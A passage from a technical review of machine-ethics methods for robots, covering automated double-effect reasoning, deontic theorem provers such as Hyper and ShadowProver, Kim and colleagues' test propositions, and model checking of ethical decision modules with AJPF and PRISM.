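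*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by contrast, uses a single state, "dead on track", for a man pushed off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, so his death is part of what stops the trolley. If the designer split this state into "on the track" and "dead", his death would become a side effect.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so closely tied to the means that it seems dishonest to treat them as separate. A designer could allow a harm to be treated as separate only when the means could work without it. A lamp with a solar-charged battery would let people see without adding to the electricity bill, so the cost is separate. But Mr Smith can't believe the lie without being deceived, so the deception can't be treated as separate.

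It might be better to change condition 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the traditional principle as concerning morally grave harms, such as causing a death. HERA applies condition 4 to anything with a utility below 0, so it treats a small electricity bill like a killing. If the designer marked some consequences as grave and applied condition 4 only to those, the house could evacuate people without any change to its causal model. Someone would still have to decide whether deceiving Mr Smith is grave, but his family and doctors can discuss that more easily than the number of variables in a program.

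### Test propositions

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, use three principles and check them partly against data. They start from an action plan, which consists of an action and the agent's reasons for it. A thief's plan might be "if I want an item in a shop and can get away with stealing it, I will steal it". They write such a plan as C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), where a is the agent, C the reasons and A the action.

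The principles are stated in quantified modal logic, which can express claims about all agents and about what is possible. Here, ◇ₐS means that agent a can rationally believe S, and P(S) means that S is physically possible. These symbols mean something else in temporal and deontic logic. A plan must pass three tests.

**Generalisation.** The agent must be able to believe that everyone with the same reasons could act in the same way, while the agent's own reasons still hold:

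◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

The thief fails this test because, if everyone who could get away with stealing did so, shops would tighten their security and the thief could no longer get away with it. An ambulance that uses its siren whenever this saves time, even without an emergency, fails if drivers would then learn to ignore sirens.

**Autonomy.** The plan must be compatible with the ethical plans of other people, unless they have given informed consent. For another person b, with reasons C′ and action A′, the test is

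◇ₐP(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬◇ₐP(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

Two plans are compatible if both actions can happen, or if the reasons for them can't both hold. Suppose a woman plans to cross the road if no cars are coming, and a passer-by pulls her back from a car she hasn't noticed. He hasn't violated her autonomy, because her plan applies only when no car is coming. Interfering with an unethical plan, such as an assault, doesn't count as a violation either.

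**Utility.** The agent must be able to believe that no alternative has higher expected utility. The test considers only alternatives that pass the other two tests, so this method also puts duties before utility.

When the designer fills in a particular plan, each test becomes a test proposition, a statement about the world that is either true or false. The principles determine which propositions have to be true, and data show whether they are. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. They also consider a car that joins a main road without waiting for a gap. This is dangerous where other drivers don't expect it but can be acceptable where they do, so surveys of local drivers would help decide the utility test.

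Kim and colleagues keep ethical principles separate from data because what people do or approve of doesn't show what they ought to do. HERA can relax this separation. In one example, a robot starts with a 50% belief that baking a cake is good. It assumes that people are four times as likely to praise a cake if cakes are good, so its belief rises to 80% after it hears one person praise a cake. For Kim and colleagues, the praise is evidence of what people value, which matters for calculating utility but can't establish an ethical principle.

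The autonomy test depends on what is possible rather than what is likely. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Braking passes the test because the driver can rationally believe that the second car might stop in time, even if this is improbable. Failing to brake is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans. Since braking is the only option left, the driver should brake without comparing utilities. The same reasoning would require braking even if the vehicle behind were a coach and a crash would very probably kill thirty passengers.

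The generalisation test also depends on how the designer describes the reasons. A thief who steals only on 29 February could argue that shops wouldn't add security for such a rare event. Kim and colleagues require the reasons to be the most general ones that the agent takes to justify the action, so the date is left out if the thief doesn't care about it. For a program, engineers would have to decide which parts of an "if ... then" rule are reasons and which are incidental.

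Kim and colleagues' work is also further from working software than HERA is. They borrow the notation of modal logic without defining a system of inference, so a theorem prover couldn't use their formulas as they stand. They think generating test propositions automatically is fairly straightforward, though less so for the utility test.

### Presents and a noisy child

Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, give an example in which three principles lead to three different actions. It is almost Christmas, and a mother hasn't wrapped her presents. A video game would keep her child quiet, but the designers assume that playing it is bad for the child. The house can do nothing, turn on the game, or turn on the game and remind the mother about the presents. Without a reminder, she will watch her favourite television programme, which has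 higher utility than wrapping presents.

They give no numbers, so suppose playing the game has a utility of −2, watching television +8 and wrapping presents +6. The totals are then 6 for the game alone, 4 for the game with a reminder, and 0 for doing nothing.

Utilitarianism favours the game without a reminder. The Kantian duty rules out that option because it uses the child merely as a means to a quiet evening for the mother, but permits the game with a reminder because the child benefits from the presents. The doctrine of double effect rules out both options because the child's playing, a bad effect, produces the quiet that the mother needs.

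Kim and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their tests would probably favour the game alone. Games could still keep children quiet if every parent used them, and a child who had planned to draw can ignore the game, so the choice then depends on utility. Data could reverse this result, for instance by showing that games stop quieting children who play every day.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Choice |
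|---|---|---|
| Kantian duty first, then utility | Causal model, system goals, how each consequence affects each person, utilities | Game with a reminder |
| Kantian duty with a threshold | The same, plus the threshold | Game alone if the threshold is below 2, otherwise game with a reminder |
| Double effect | Causal model, intentions, utilities | Nothing |
| Kim and colleagues' three tests | Reasons for each action, other people's plans, utilities, data on how people behave | Probably the game alone |

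Doing nothing seems too cautious when the harm is an evening of video games. If condition 4 covered only grave harms, double effect would permit the game with or without a reminder, and the house would need another rule to choose between those two options.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could apply several principles and ask people when the answers differ. This would work well here, because the house could ask the mother. But during a fire at night, the house would need an answer that somebody had chosen in advance.

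## Proving that an action is permitted

The robots that Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2006 must prove that an action is permitted before they perform it. HERA instead tests an action by calculating values in a causal model.

People supply the premises of the proof. They select an ethical code, write it as formulas, and add an ontology (the non-ethical concepts that the code relies on, with general truths about them) and facts about the robot's workplace. When the search for a proof is inconclusive and human overseers take over, they use an interactive program that sends their questions to theorem provers and model finders. Model finders look for a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

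Bringsjord and colleagues think proof is worth the effort because it gives people grounds to trust the robot. A robot that behaved well in a thousand trials can still misbehave in the next one, whereas a valid proof from true premises can't have a false conclusion. The overseers also have to be able to read the proof. Many automated provers use resolution, whose output almost nobody can follow. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore choose natural deduction, which resembles the way mathematicians argue. They suppose something, work out what follows, and then draw a conclusion that no longer depends on the supposition.

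### Two robots in intensive care

The example takes place at night in an intensive-care unit. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. R1 could end the life support without authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise die soon. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. In the formulas, *term* and *delay* stand for these actions. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether each robot takes its action.

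| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps the life support on | +!! (best) | − (bad) |
| R1 ends the life support | −! (very bad) | −!! (worst) |

Bringsjord and colleagues use signs instead of numbers so as not to suggest that the outcomes have to measure utility.

The hospital can choose among four codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J* extends it to R2. O is a humane code for R2, and O* extends it to R1. In the formulas, ⊙₁P means "R1 ought to see to it that P", and Δ₁P means "R1 sees to it that P":

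- J → ⊙₁term
- J* → J, and J* → ⊙₂delay
- O → ⊙₂¬delay
- O* → O, and O* → ⊙₁¬term

The overseers suppose each code in turn and ask the prover whether the best outcome follows. For O*, it does:

1. O* (the code in force)
2. O (from line 1, because O* includes O)
3. ⊙₂¬delay (from line 2)
4. ⊙₁¬term (from line 1)
5. Δ₂¬delay and Δ₁¬term (from lines 3 and 4, if the robots do their duty)
6. +!! (from line 5 and the table of outcomes)

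The other codes fail for different reasons. Under J, R1 ends the life support, so the outcome is −! or −!!. Under J*, it is −!!. O is compatible with the best outcome but doesn't guarantee it, because O places no requirements on R1. A model finder could show this by finding a scenario in which R2 gives the drug and R1 ends the life support.

Line 5 needs a premise about the robots themselves, since having a duty doesn't imply fulfilling it. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations: if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it does see to it that P (⊙ₐ⊙ₐP → ΔₐP). In Horty's logic, this is equivalent to assuming that the robots do everything they ought to do, because every duty is stringent. A robot's duties depend on how its available actions compare, not on which one it picks, so if it has a duty, every available action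 trivially guarantees that it has that duty.

Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that people could prove this premise with the interactive program, because the premise resembles a theorem about necessity. But it can't be a theorem of Horty's logic, because an agent in that logic can take a dominated action and so break its duty. The proof shows what follows if the robots comply with O*, so it would still be valid if a programming error made R1 end the life support and the patient died.

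The prover's premises for O also leave out part of the method, the default that a robot performs only provably permitted actions. O has no rule about life support, so R1 can't prove that ending it is permitted. Under the default, R1 would stop and ask, and the patient would stay alive. The prover answers "no" because it lacks this premise. A hospital that wants to compare codes as the robots will apply them has to include it.

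Stopping to ask can also cause harm. The life support stays on while R1 waits for the overseers, but R2's patient goes without the painkiller while R2 waits, which is the outcome O* was supposed to prevent.

### The same example in another prover

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) rebuilt the example in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* and ran it on Hyper, the prover that found the contradiction in the case of the thief. They kept the four codes and the table of outcomes but replaced Horty's logic with standard deontic logic, reasoning that the two aren't essentially different. In their version, "R1 ends the life support" is an ordinary statement that is true or false in each possible world.

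They then translated the formulas into a description logic, a kind of language for classifying things and the links between them. "It ought to be that q" becomes "every world linked to this one is a q-world". The axiom that duties never conflict becomes "every world is linked to at least one world". A program can then quickly translate the result into Hyper's input format.

Hyper looks for contradictions, so Furbach and colleagues tested whether O* guarantees the best outcome by assuming the opposite. They combined the codes and outcomes with the assumptions that O* is in force and that some ideal world lacks the best outcome. Hyper found a contradiction, so O* does guarantee the best outcome. Further tests showed that J, J* and O don't. The test for O* took 0.048 seconds, or 2.596 seconds including the translation into Hyper's format. Pellet, a reasoning program for description logics, took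 2.548 seconds for the same test.

This agrees with the original result but proves something slightly different. Furbach and colleagues' test covers only ideal worlds, where everyone does their duty by definition, so it shows that under O* the best outcome ought to happen. They write that it "will come to pass", but proving that would require assuming that the robots comply, which they don't do.

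Using a simpler logic does no harm here, because each robot controls its own action and neither faces a gamble. For the robot choosing between two hospital corridors, the simpler logic would bring back the mistake that Horty's logic was designed to avoid. Furbach and colleagues also reused the formulas but not the software, and Hyper doesn't produce natural-deduction proofs for overseers to read.

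Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, point out that any application that already uses Hyper, such as the question-answering system LogAnswer, can easily add deontic reasoning. Hyper can also find redundant rules. To test a rule, an engineer removes it from the code and adds its negation. If the result is contradictory, the other rules already imply the removed rule.

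### Beliefs, intentions and time

The logic in the hospital example can't express when something happens, or what an agent believes or intends. It also can't express "every patient", so a designer would have to write a separate formula for each one. Bringsjord's group developed a richer logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). It includes first-order logic, which can express "all" and "some", and the event calculus, a standard way of recording which facts each event makes true or false. It also has operators for what agents perceive, know, believe, desire, intend, tell each other and ought to do. Each operator specifies an agent and a time.

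*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) explains why "knows" has to be a special operator. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary relation, a prover could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the premises. A module that reasons about what nurses and patients know would encounter this problem constantly.

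Duties in DCEC are conditional. The formula O(a, t, φ, ψ) means that at time t, agent a ought to bring about ψ if φ is true. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) adds a rule for acting on such duties, in a simplified version of the calculus. If an agent believes φ, and believes that it ought to bring about ψ if φ, then ψ becomes one of its goals. In the surgeon case, Jones would have two goals that are odd together but not contradictory: to operate and, because he believes he won't operate, not to tell the patient that he will.

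The group's prover, ShadowProver, uses an existing first-order prover for much of the work. In a simple example, John believes he is happy and believes he is smiling, and the program has to prove that he believes he is happy and smiling. ShadowProver replaces each statement about belief with a meaningless symbol, say A, B and C, and runs the first-order prover to derive C from A and B. When this fails, ShadowProver applies the rules for belief, which let it combine John's two beliefs into one. The new belief gets the symbol C, and the first-order prover now succeeds. Because the first-order prover receives only these symbols and not the contents of the beliefs, it can't make the mistake about Moe.

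The group had considered two alternatives. Treating the operators as ordinary relations is fast but leads to contradictions like the one about Moe. Describing the whole logic inside first-order logic is accurate but can be, in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's words, "excruciatingly slow". This second method closely resembles the one Bringsjord and colleagues had suggested in 2006 to readers who wanted to check the hospital example themselves. By 2019 the group had published ShadowProver as open-source software but had not yet proved that its algorithm is sound and complete, meaning that it proves everything the calculus can prove and nothing else.

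### Two runaway trolleys

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used DCEC to automate the doctrine of double effect. They tested the program on two cases in which a trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can push a person in front of the trolley, which stops it but kills that person. Each death counts as −1, and the net benefit must exceed 0.5, so one death in place of two is enough, with a net benefit of 1.

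| | Switch the trolley | Push the person |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Testing whether the harm is a means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | Permitted | Not permitted |

ShadowProver took another 0.57 seconds on the conditions about prohibitions and intentions for the two cases combined. The two verdicts, each on a single action, took about 4.2 seconds in total. The Nao robot had to compare five actions about once a second.

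The test for means differs from HERA's. To find out whether a harm is a means to a benefit, the program removes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the harm and checks whether the benefit still occurs. Switching the trolley still saves the other two people when the person on the side track is removed, so the harm to that person is not a means. In the pushing case, nothing stops the trolley once the person to be pushed is removed, so the harm to that person is a means.

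A designer could get HERA to permit a harm by splitting one state into two, such as "on the track" and "dead". This doesn't work with Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test, because removing the person removes both states. For the same reason, the test would catch the lie to Mr Smith however the designer described it. But it would also forbid a painful injection that cures a patient, because a patient who has been removed can't be cured, so the pain counts as a means. This is a problem for medicine in general, where the harm and the benefit nearly always involve the same patient. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition far from perfect and concede that it becomes unintuitive when two effects share an object.

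The program also has to establish what the agent intends. In the trolley cases, the premises are that the agent ought to save the two people and believes that it ought to. From these, a rule of inference in DCEC derives the agent's intention to save them. This rule partly replaces the premise, needed in the hospital example, that the robots do their duty.

A real system may have other intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car's action satisfies the doctrine, although they behave identically. To check an existing system, the program therefore needs access to that system's intentions and prohibitions. A planner with explicit goals can supply the intentions easily. A system that only turns inputs into actions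 can't, and if it reports its intentions in words, the check depends on the report being accurate.

The 2017 program also cannot represent uncertainty, so a harm either follows from the premises or doesn't. *Strength Factors* (2017) describes an uncertainty system for the same family of logics.

### When the prover finds no proof

First-order logic is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly determine, for every set of premises and every conclusion, whether the conclusion follows. A good prover will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may search forever if none does. DCEC contains first-order logic, so it is undecidable too. A robot has to stop searching at some point, and if it hasn't found a proof by then, it can't tell whether none exists or whether it needed more time.

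The 2006 method is cautious because it refers any action without a proof of permission to the overseers. The double-effect program is less cautious about bad intentions. It has to prove that the agent intends at least one good effect, but it assumes that the agent intends no bad effects unless it finds a proof otherwise. If time runs out after it has proved the good intention but before it has found a bad one, it treats the agent as having no bad intentions.

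The condition that the action isn't forbidden is harder to interpret because the printed formula contains a mistake. Read literally, it passes an action only if the program *can't* prove the action permitted. An engineer could correct it in two ways. Deleting a "not" gives the permissive default, where the program passes the action unless it can prove the action forbidden. Changing "can't prove" to "can prove" gives the cautious default, where the program passes the action only if it can prove the action permitted. If the proof search times out, the permissive version passes the action and the cautious version blocks it. The mistake would be easy to miss in testing because the literal and permissive formulas both pass an action that no rule covers.

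With a less expressive logic, the module can always get an answer. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, return to the logic of the hospital example. They note that the original implementation could check proofs but had no search procedure that was guaranteed to stop, and that it didn't explain failures. Their algorithm detects loops in the search and always ends with either a proof or a counter-model, which is a description of a situation where the premises hold and the conclusion doesn't. For code O, the counter-model would describe the night on which R1 ends the life support. An overseer can learn much more from that description than from a bare "no".

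They apply the algorithm to three questions: what an agent's duties are in a given situation, whether a choice it is considering complies with them, and whether it can still fulfil all of them together. The second question is the one a rule-checking module must answer. A robot could use the third to detect that it is heading for a dilemma.

A method that eventually reaches an answer may still reach it too late. Lyon and van Berkel cite a result that deciding formulas in the basic logic of "seeing to it that", without duties, is NEXPTIME-complete when there are several agents. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the formula, whatever the algorithm. Adding duties can't make the problem easier. Lyon and van Berkel accept that such methods might not suit decisions that an agent must make fast.

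| Logic | What it adds | Is the search sure to end? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic, in Hyper | What ought to be the case | Yes |
| Horty's logic, with Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm | Which agent ought to do what | Yes, but it may take exponential time |
| DCEC, in ShadowProver | Beliefs, intentions, time, "all" and "some" | No |

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that the code, the ontology and the local facts would total no more than four million formulas, and they thought provers could already reason over sets of that size fast enough. They give no calculation for the figure, which is about 100,000 times the number of formulas in the trolley cases. The number of formulas is also a poor guide to how long a proof will take, since a program can find one entry among four million patient records almost instantly, but a handful of formulas about "all" and "some" can keep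 a prover searching forever.

One way to save time is to call the prover rarely. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) presents a design with several layers. A fast, shallow layer checks whether a situation calls for ethical reasoning at all. If it does, the next layer looks for a similar case the robot has already decided. The robot uses DCEC only if that layer gives no confident answer. This should work well for routine decisions, but the fast layer becomes the weakest point, because the prover never examines a danger that the fast layer missed.

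Doing the proofs in advance also helps. The hospital example does this by comparing codes before the robots are switched on. A manufacturer could also prove general results, such as "under O*, R1 may never end life support without authorisation", and let the robot look them up. The robot would then need to search for a proof at the bedside only in situations that no stored result covers. In those situations, the module should look for a proof of prohibition as well as a proof of permission, and record a timeout as a separate result, so that overseers can tell whether the robot found a reason against the action or ran out of time.

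### The work of formalising

People still have to write the formulas, and even specialists make mistakes. In the hospital example, the formula for J* has R2 delay the drug, but the English version beside it names R1. In the double-effect paper, besides the extra "not", the printed test for means is reversed, so it removes the formulas it should keep and keeps the rest. A theorem prover can't catch such mistakes unless they lead to a contradiction, because it proves consequences of a wrong formula just as reliably as those of a correct one.

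Software can do some of the translation. Bringsjord's RAIR Lab has built a parser that converts a subset of English into DCEC. Language models accept far more varied English, and researchers have combined them with theorem provers that check the results. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) criticises most of these combinations for using one fixed logic, usually first-order logic, and allows the logic to be changed. The choice of logic matters for duties because a fluent translation into the wrong one can reproduce the surgeon's contradiction.

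Formulas also need testing against cases where people already know the right answer. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for running such tests with existing provers and model finders. It defines the deontic operators inside higher-order logic, which can make statements about properties as well as about things. For example, "it ought to be that q" can be written as "q is true in every world that is ideal from the standpoint of this one", which lets a general-purpose prover work with duties. To try a different deontic logic, the designer changes the definition and reruns the same examples.

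With LogiKEy, a designer could enter the surgeon's rules, add that he doesn't operate, and find the contradiction within minutes. The designer could then switch to a conditional logic and see whether the contradiction disappears and what else changes. This is a good use of a prover because the designer doesn't need an immediate answer. Higher-order logic is at least as hard to automate as first-order logic, so LogiKEy seems better suited to designing a rule set than to running it on a robot.

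Recent work extends the range of rules that designers can formalise. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) analyses a real law and includes lemmas for a proof assistant. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) adds duties to the situation calculus, another standard logic of action. A program checks whether a duty holds after a series of actions by working backwards one action at a time until only a question about the starting situation is left. A ward robot could use this to work out that it has a duty to alert a nurse because a patient pressed the call button three steps earlier.

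Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Licato (2026) still defend the general approach in *Only Logic Can Save Us From Powerful-and-Autonomous AI & Robots*, which makes the case to general readers through four *Star Trek* episodes in which logic defeats a destructive machine. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects to programs that start from moral intuitions encoded as axioms about actions, such as "do not harm", and formalises Kant's test of universal law instead.

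Bringsjord and colleagues leave that choice to the people who select the code, but their method cannot be used if nobody can formulate a code for the robot. They recommend that engineers build no robots for life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can state the governing principles in clear English.

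## Model checking the rule-checker before use

The hospital proof assumed that the robots do whatever their code of conduct requires. Model checking can test this kind of assumption on a robot's program before anyone switches the robot on.

Dennis and Fisher use MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages), a framework that can check the agent program itself. Most model checkers instead work on a simplified description of the program, which an engineer has to write and may get wrong. MCAPL's two main parts are the agent infrastructure layer (AIL), a toolkit for building interpreters for BDI languages in Java, and Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), the model checker. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, which runs ordinary Java programs on a modified virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in a run and try a different execution path.

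### Exploring every run

A BDI agent's actions depend on the information it receives. The engineer therefore replaces the outside world with a small program, called a verification environment, that answers the agent's requests for information at random. AJPF runs the agent with one set of answers until the run ends or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined. It then backtracks to the last request, supplies different answers, and continues until it has tried them all. Bremner and colleagues compare this to exhaustive testing. If the agent requests ten yes-or-no facts at once, AJPF has to try 1,024 combinations.

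AJPF's specification language has the temporal operators □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"), plus operators for the agent's mental states, such as B(r, p), which means robot r believes p. AJPF can evaluate such statements because the AIL stores every agent's beliefs, goals and intentions in the same format. If the agent records its selected action as a belief, an engineer can write rules about what it selects. For the ward robot, □(B(r, selected(morphine)) → B(r, on_chart(morphine))) means the robot never selects morphine unless it believes morphine is on the chart.

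### A hole in the middle of a grid

The e-pucks' consequence engine was written in Python, but AJPF needs Java and a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine in Java and replaced the arena with a 5-by-5 grid. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

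AJPF verified that the robot always reaches its target. It could not verify that no human ever falls, because the hole is sometimes between the robot and human 2.

Dennis and colleagues then tried a narrower property. They had the environment report whenever a human was in danger and whenever the robot had a safe path to that human. The reports don't affect the robot's choices, but AJPF can use them. For human 1, the property is

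□((B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole)))

The formula means that whenever the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never afterwards believes that human 1 has fallen. Without the outer brackets, the formula would apply only to runs in which human 1 is in danger, with a safe path available, at every moment.

AJPF verified this property for human 1 and the equivalent one for human 2. Dennis and colleagues had not necessarily expected both to hold, because the robot can't save both humans if they step towards the hole together. But whenever this happened, the hole lay between the robot and human 2, so the robot had no safe path to human 2 and the property required nothing of it. The robot was in this position because it couldn't detect any danger until a human had moved, so it always began by driving to the far corner, the closest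 point to its target that it could safely reach.

The property for human 2 is therefore true but not very reassuring. Dennis and colleagues exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates how likely an outcome is. Human 1 never falls, but human 2 falls with a probability of 0.71875, or 23 times in 32. The results are very different from those of the e-puck trials:

| | At least one human stays out of the hole | Both stay out |
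|---|---|---|
| Grid, calculated by PRISM | 100% | 28% |
| E-pucks, 33 runs | 58% | 9% |

The main reason is that the grid is crude. In it, the robot can cross the whole arena in one step and the humans move at random, whereas the e-pucks drove steadily towards the hole. PRISM's figures are therefore a poor guide to how the real robots behave, even though they are exact for the grid.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without any arena. They gave it four abstract actions and let the environment attach any combination of four outcomes to each: the human falls, the robot falls, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. This gives 65,536 cases. AJPF verified that the engine selects an action that it predicts will let the human fall only if it predicts the same for the other three actions. It also verified that the engine selects an action that makes the robot fall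 only if every alternative does the same or causes the human to fall or have a collision.

These results hold for any arena, but only if each outcome occurs at most once per action. The engine adds up severities, so if the environment had been able to attach three human collisions to an action, AJPF would have found a case where the engine lets somebody fall to avoid the collisions.

### Asimov's laws in three formulas

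According to Bremner and colleagues, the grid study showed how hard it is to extract an accurate model from decision-making code that is tightly embedded in a larger Python program. They therefore wrote the decision module of their Nao robot as a separate BDI program, using a Python library they had built for this purpose, and used software to translate it into a Java model for AJPF. Automatic translation avoids the errors of translating by hand, but AJPF still doesn't check the code that runs on the robot. For full assurance, they recommend building a model checker that works on Python directly.

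The module chooses between tasks, such as walking to a location or intercepting the human. They checked the version that applies when a human has given an order. For each pair of tasks and each of Asimov's laws, the environment reports that one task is better, that the other is better, or that they are equally good. Let t₁ ≺₁ t₂ mean that task t₁ is better than t₂ under the first law (it keeps the human further from danger), and define ≺₂ and ≺₃ in the same way for obeying the order and for the robot's own safety. The three properties are:

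- First law: □(B(selected(t₁)) → ¬(t₂ ≺₁ t₁))
- Second law: □((B(selected(t₁)) ∧ t₂ ≺₂ t₁) → t₁ ≺₁ t₂)
- Third law: □((B(selected(t₁)) ∧ t₂ ≺₃ t₁) → (t₁ ≺₁ t₂ ∨ t₁ ≺₂ t₂))

With these properties, the module never selects a task that is worse for the human. It selects a task that follows orders less closely only if that task is safer for the human, and a task more dangerous for the robot only if the alternative is worse under the first or second law.

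The formulas above follow Bremner and colleagues' explanations in words. Their printed formula for the first law reverses the two tasks, and the one for the third law swaps danger to the human with danger to the robot. As printed, the third-law formula applies only when the module selects a task that is worse for the human. A module that obeys the first law never does this, so it would pass the check however badly it handled the third law. Engineers should therefore also check that the condition of each "if ... then" property can be met.

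AJPF verified each property in under a minute with two tasks, but with three, Bremner and colleagues stopped it after a week without a result. Two tasks can compare in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways under the three laws. Three tasks form three pairs, which makes 27³ = 19,683 combinations, not counting differences in how far the robot has to walk and how long it can wait.

All three properties apply only when the module has selected a task, so a module that never selected one would satisfy them. Bremner and colleagues therefore also tried to verify that the module eventually selects a task, but AJPF quickly found a counterexample. The environment could report circular comparisons, with t₁ better than t₂, t₂ better than t₃, and t₃ better than t₁. No task is then the best, so the module selects nothing.

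Real distances can't go round in a circle, so they ruled such cases out. This let AJPF verify that the module eventually selects a task, which took about three days, and it also made the other three checks possible:

| | Two tasks | Three tasks, without circular comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| States | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 73 hours |
| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours |

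The extra task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400, even with the simplifying assumptions. Bremner and colleagues supported the assumptions with informal proofs and suggested that a run-time monitor could check them while the robot is working.

They consider three tasks enough because the robot's ethical layer adds three tasks when the human is in danger. In their experiments, however, the robot compared five tasks, those three and the two original ones. The result probably holds for five tasks too, since the module compares every pair of tasks in the same way, but AJPF did not verify this.

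### Four properties of an unmanned aircraft

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check how an Ethan agent responds when an intruder aircraft approaches head-on. The intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, so AJPF explored every order in which the agent might try its three emergency plans. The agent had four ethical concerns: the rule about turning right (φ₁, rank 2), the low-flying rule (φ₂, rank 2), hitting objects on the ground (φ₃, rank 3) and hitting an aircraft (φ₄, rank 4). In the formulas, concern(φ) means that the selected plan risks breaking φ, and others(...) means that every untried plan risks breaking at least one concern in the list.

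- □(B concern(φ₁) → B others(φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄))
- □(B concern(φ₂) → B others(φ₂, φ₃, φ₄))
- □(B concern(φ₃) → B others(φ₃, φ₄))
- □(B concern(φ₄) → B others(φ₄))

AJPF verified each formula in 21 to 25 seconds and explored only 54 states. Together, the formulas show that when the agent risks breaking a concern, every remaining plan risks breaking one at least as serious.

This is weaker than always choosing the most ethical plan. Suppose the agent has turned left and the intruder has followed. Ethan now ranks returning to base above an emergency landing. An agent that tried the landing first would still satisfy all four formulas, because returning to base also risks breaking φ₄, the most serious concern. Dennis and colleagues mention that further properties of this kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan. For this scenario, one such property could be that the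 agent never selects the landing before it has tried returning to base.

They call the work preliminary. AJPF's specification language had no way to refer to ethical concerns, so they gave the agent extra beliefs used only for verification. They consider this undesirable because such beliefs can change what a program does. They also leave open how well the method scales to larger agents.

### Correct code and correct verdicts

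Dennis and Fisher divide the properties from their own work into two kinds. Some establish that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, as in the checks on Asimov's laws and Ethan's ranking. Others establish that the designer chose the right rules, by testing whether the program gives the right answer in particular scenarios. This resembles the usual engineering distinction between verification and validation. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, sums up that distinction with two questions from the software engineer Barry Boehm: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?"

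Model checking can help with both. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing and may have up to four options: a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty road and an empty field. AJPF tried every combination of available options and checked, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. For the smart home, Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the house evacuates people whenever there is a fire, whatever the time of day.

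Both checks are still needed when the people affected have approved the rules, though some designers argue that approval makes the module "correct by construction" and the checks unnecessary. People approve a description of the rules, and the code may not match it, as with the misnumbered listing in Ethan's brake-failure case. People also can't easily foresee what a set of rules implies, as with the smart home that would not evacuate.

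Scenario checks work only where people agree on the right answer, and they often disagree about dilemmas like the trolley problem. Engineers can leave out the disputed cases and still test many clear ones. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a module that learns its users' values could repeat these tests while in use and alert someone if those values conflict with standard ethics.

### Rules for a patient who refuses medicine

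Some checks need only the rules, without an agent program or a simulated world. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) applies such checks to a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The robot's rules are fuzzy, meaning that a statement such as "the illness is severe" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Nine rules derive the risk of physical harm from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition. Under three more rules, the robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again immediately if it is high.

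They turn the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for statements and bars stand for rules. A token in a circle means that the statement holds. When all the circles leading to a bar have tokens, the rule fires and puts a token in the circle for its conclusion. The program then draws a graph of all the patterns of tokens that can arise from a given start and searches it for four kinds of mistake:

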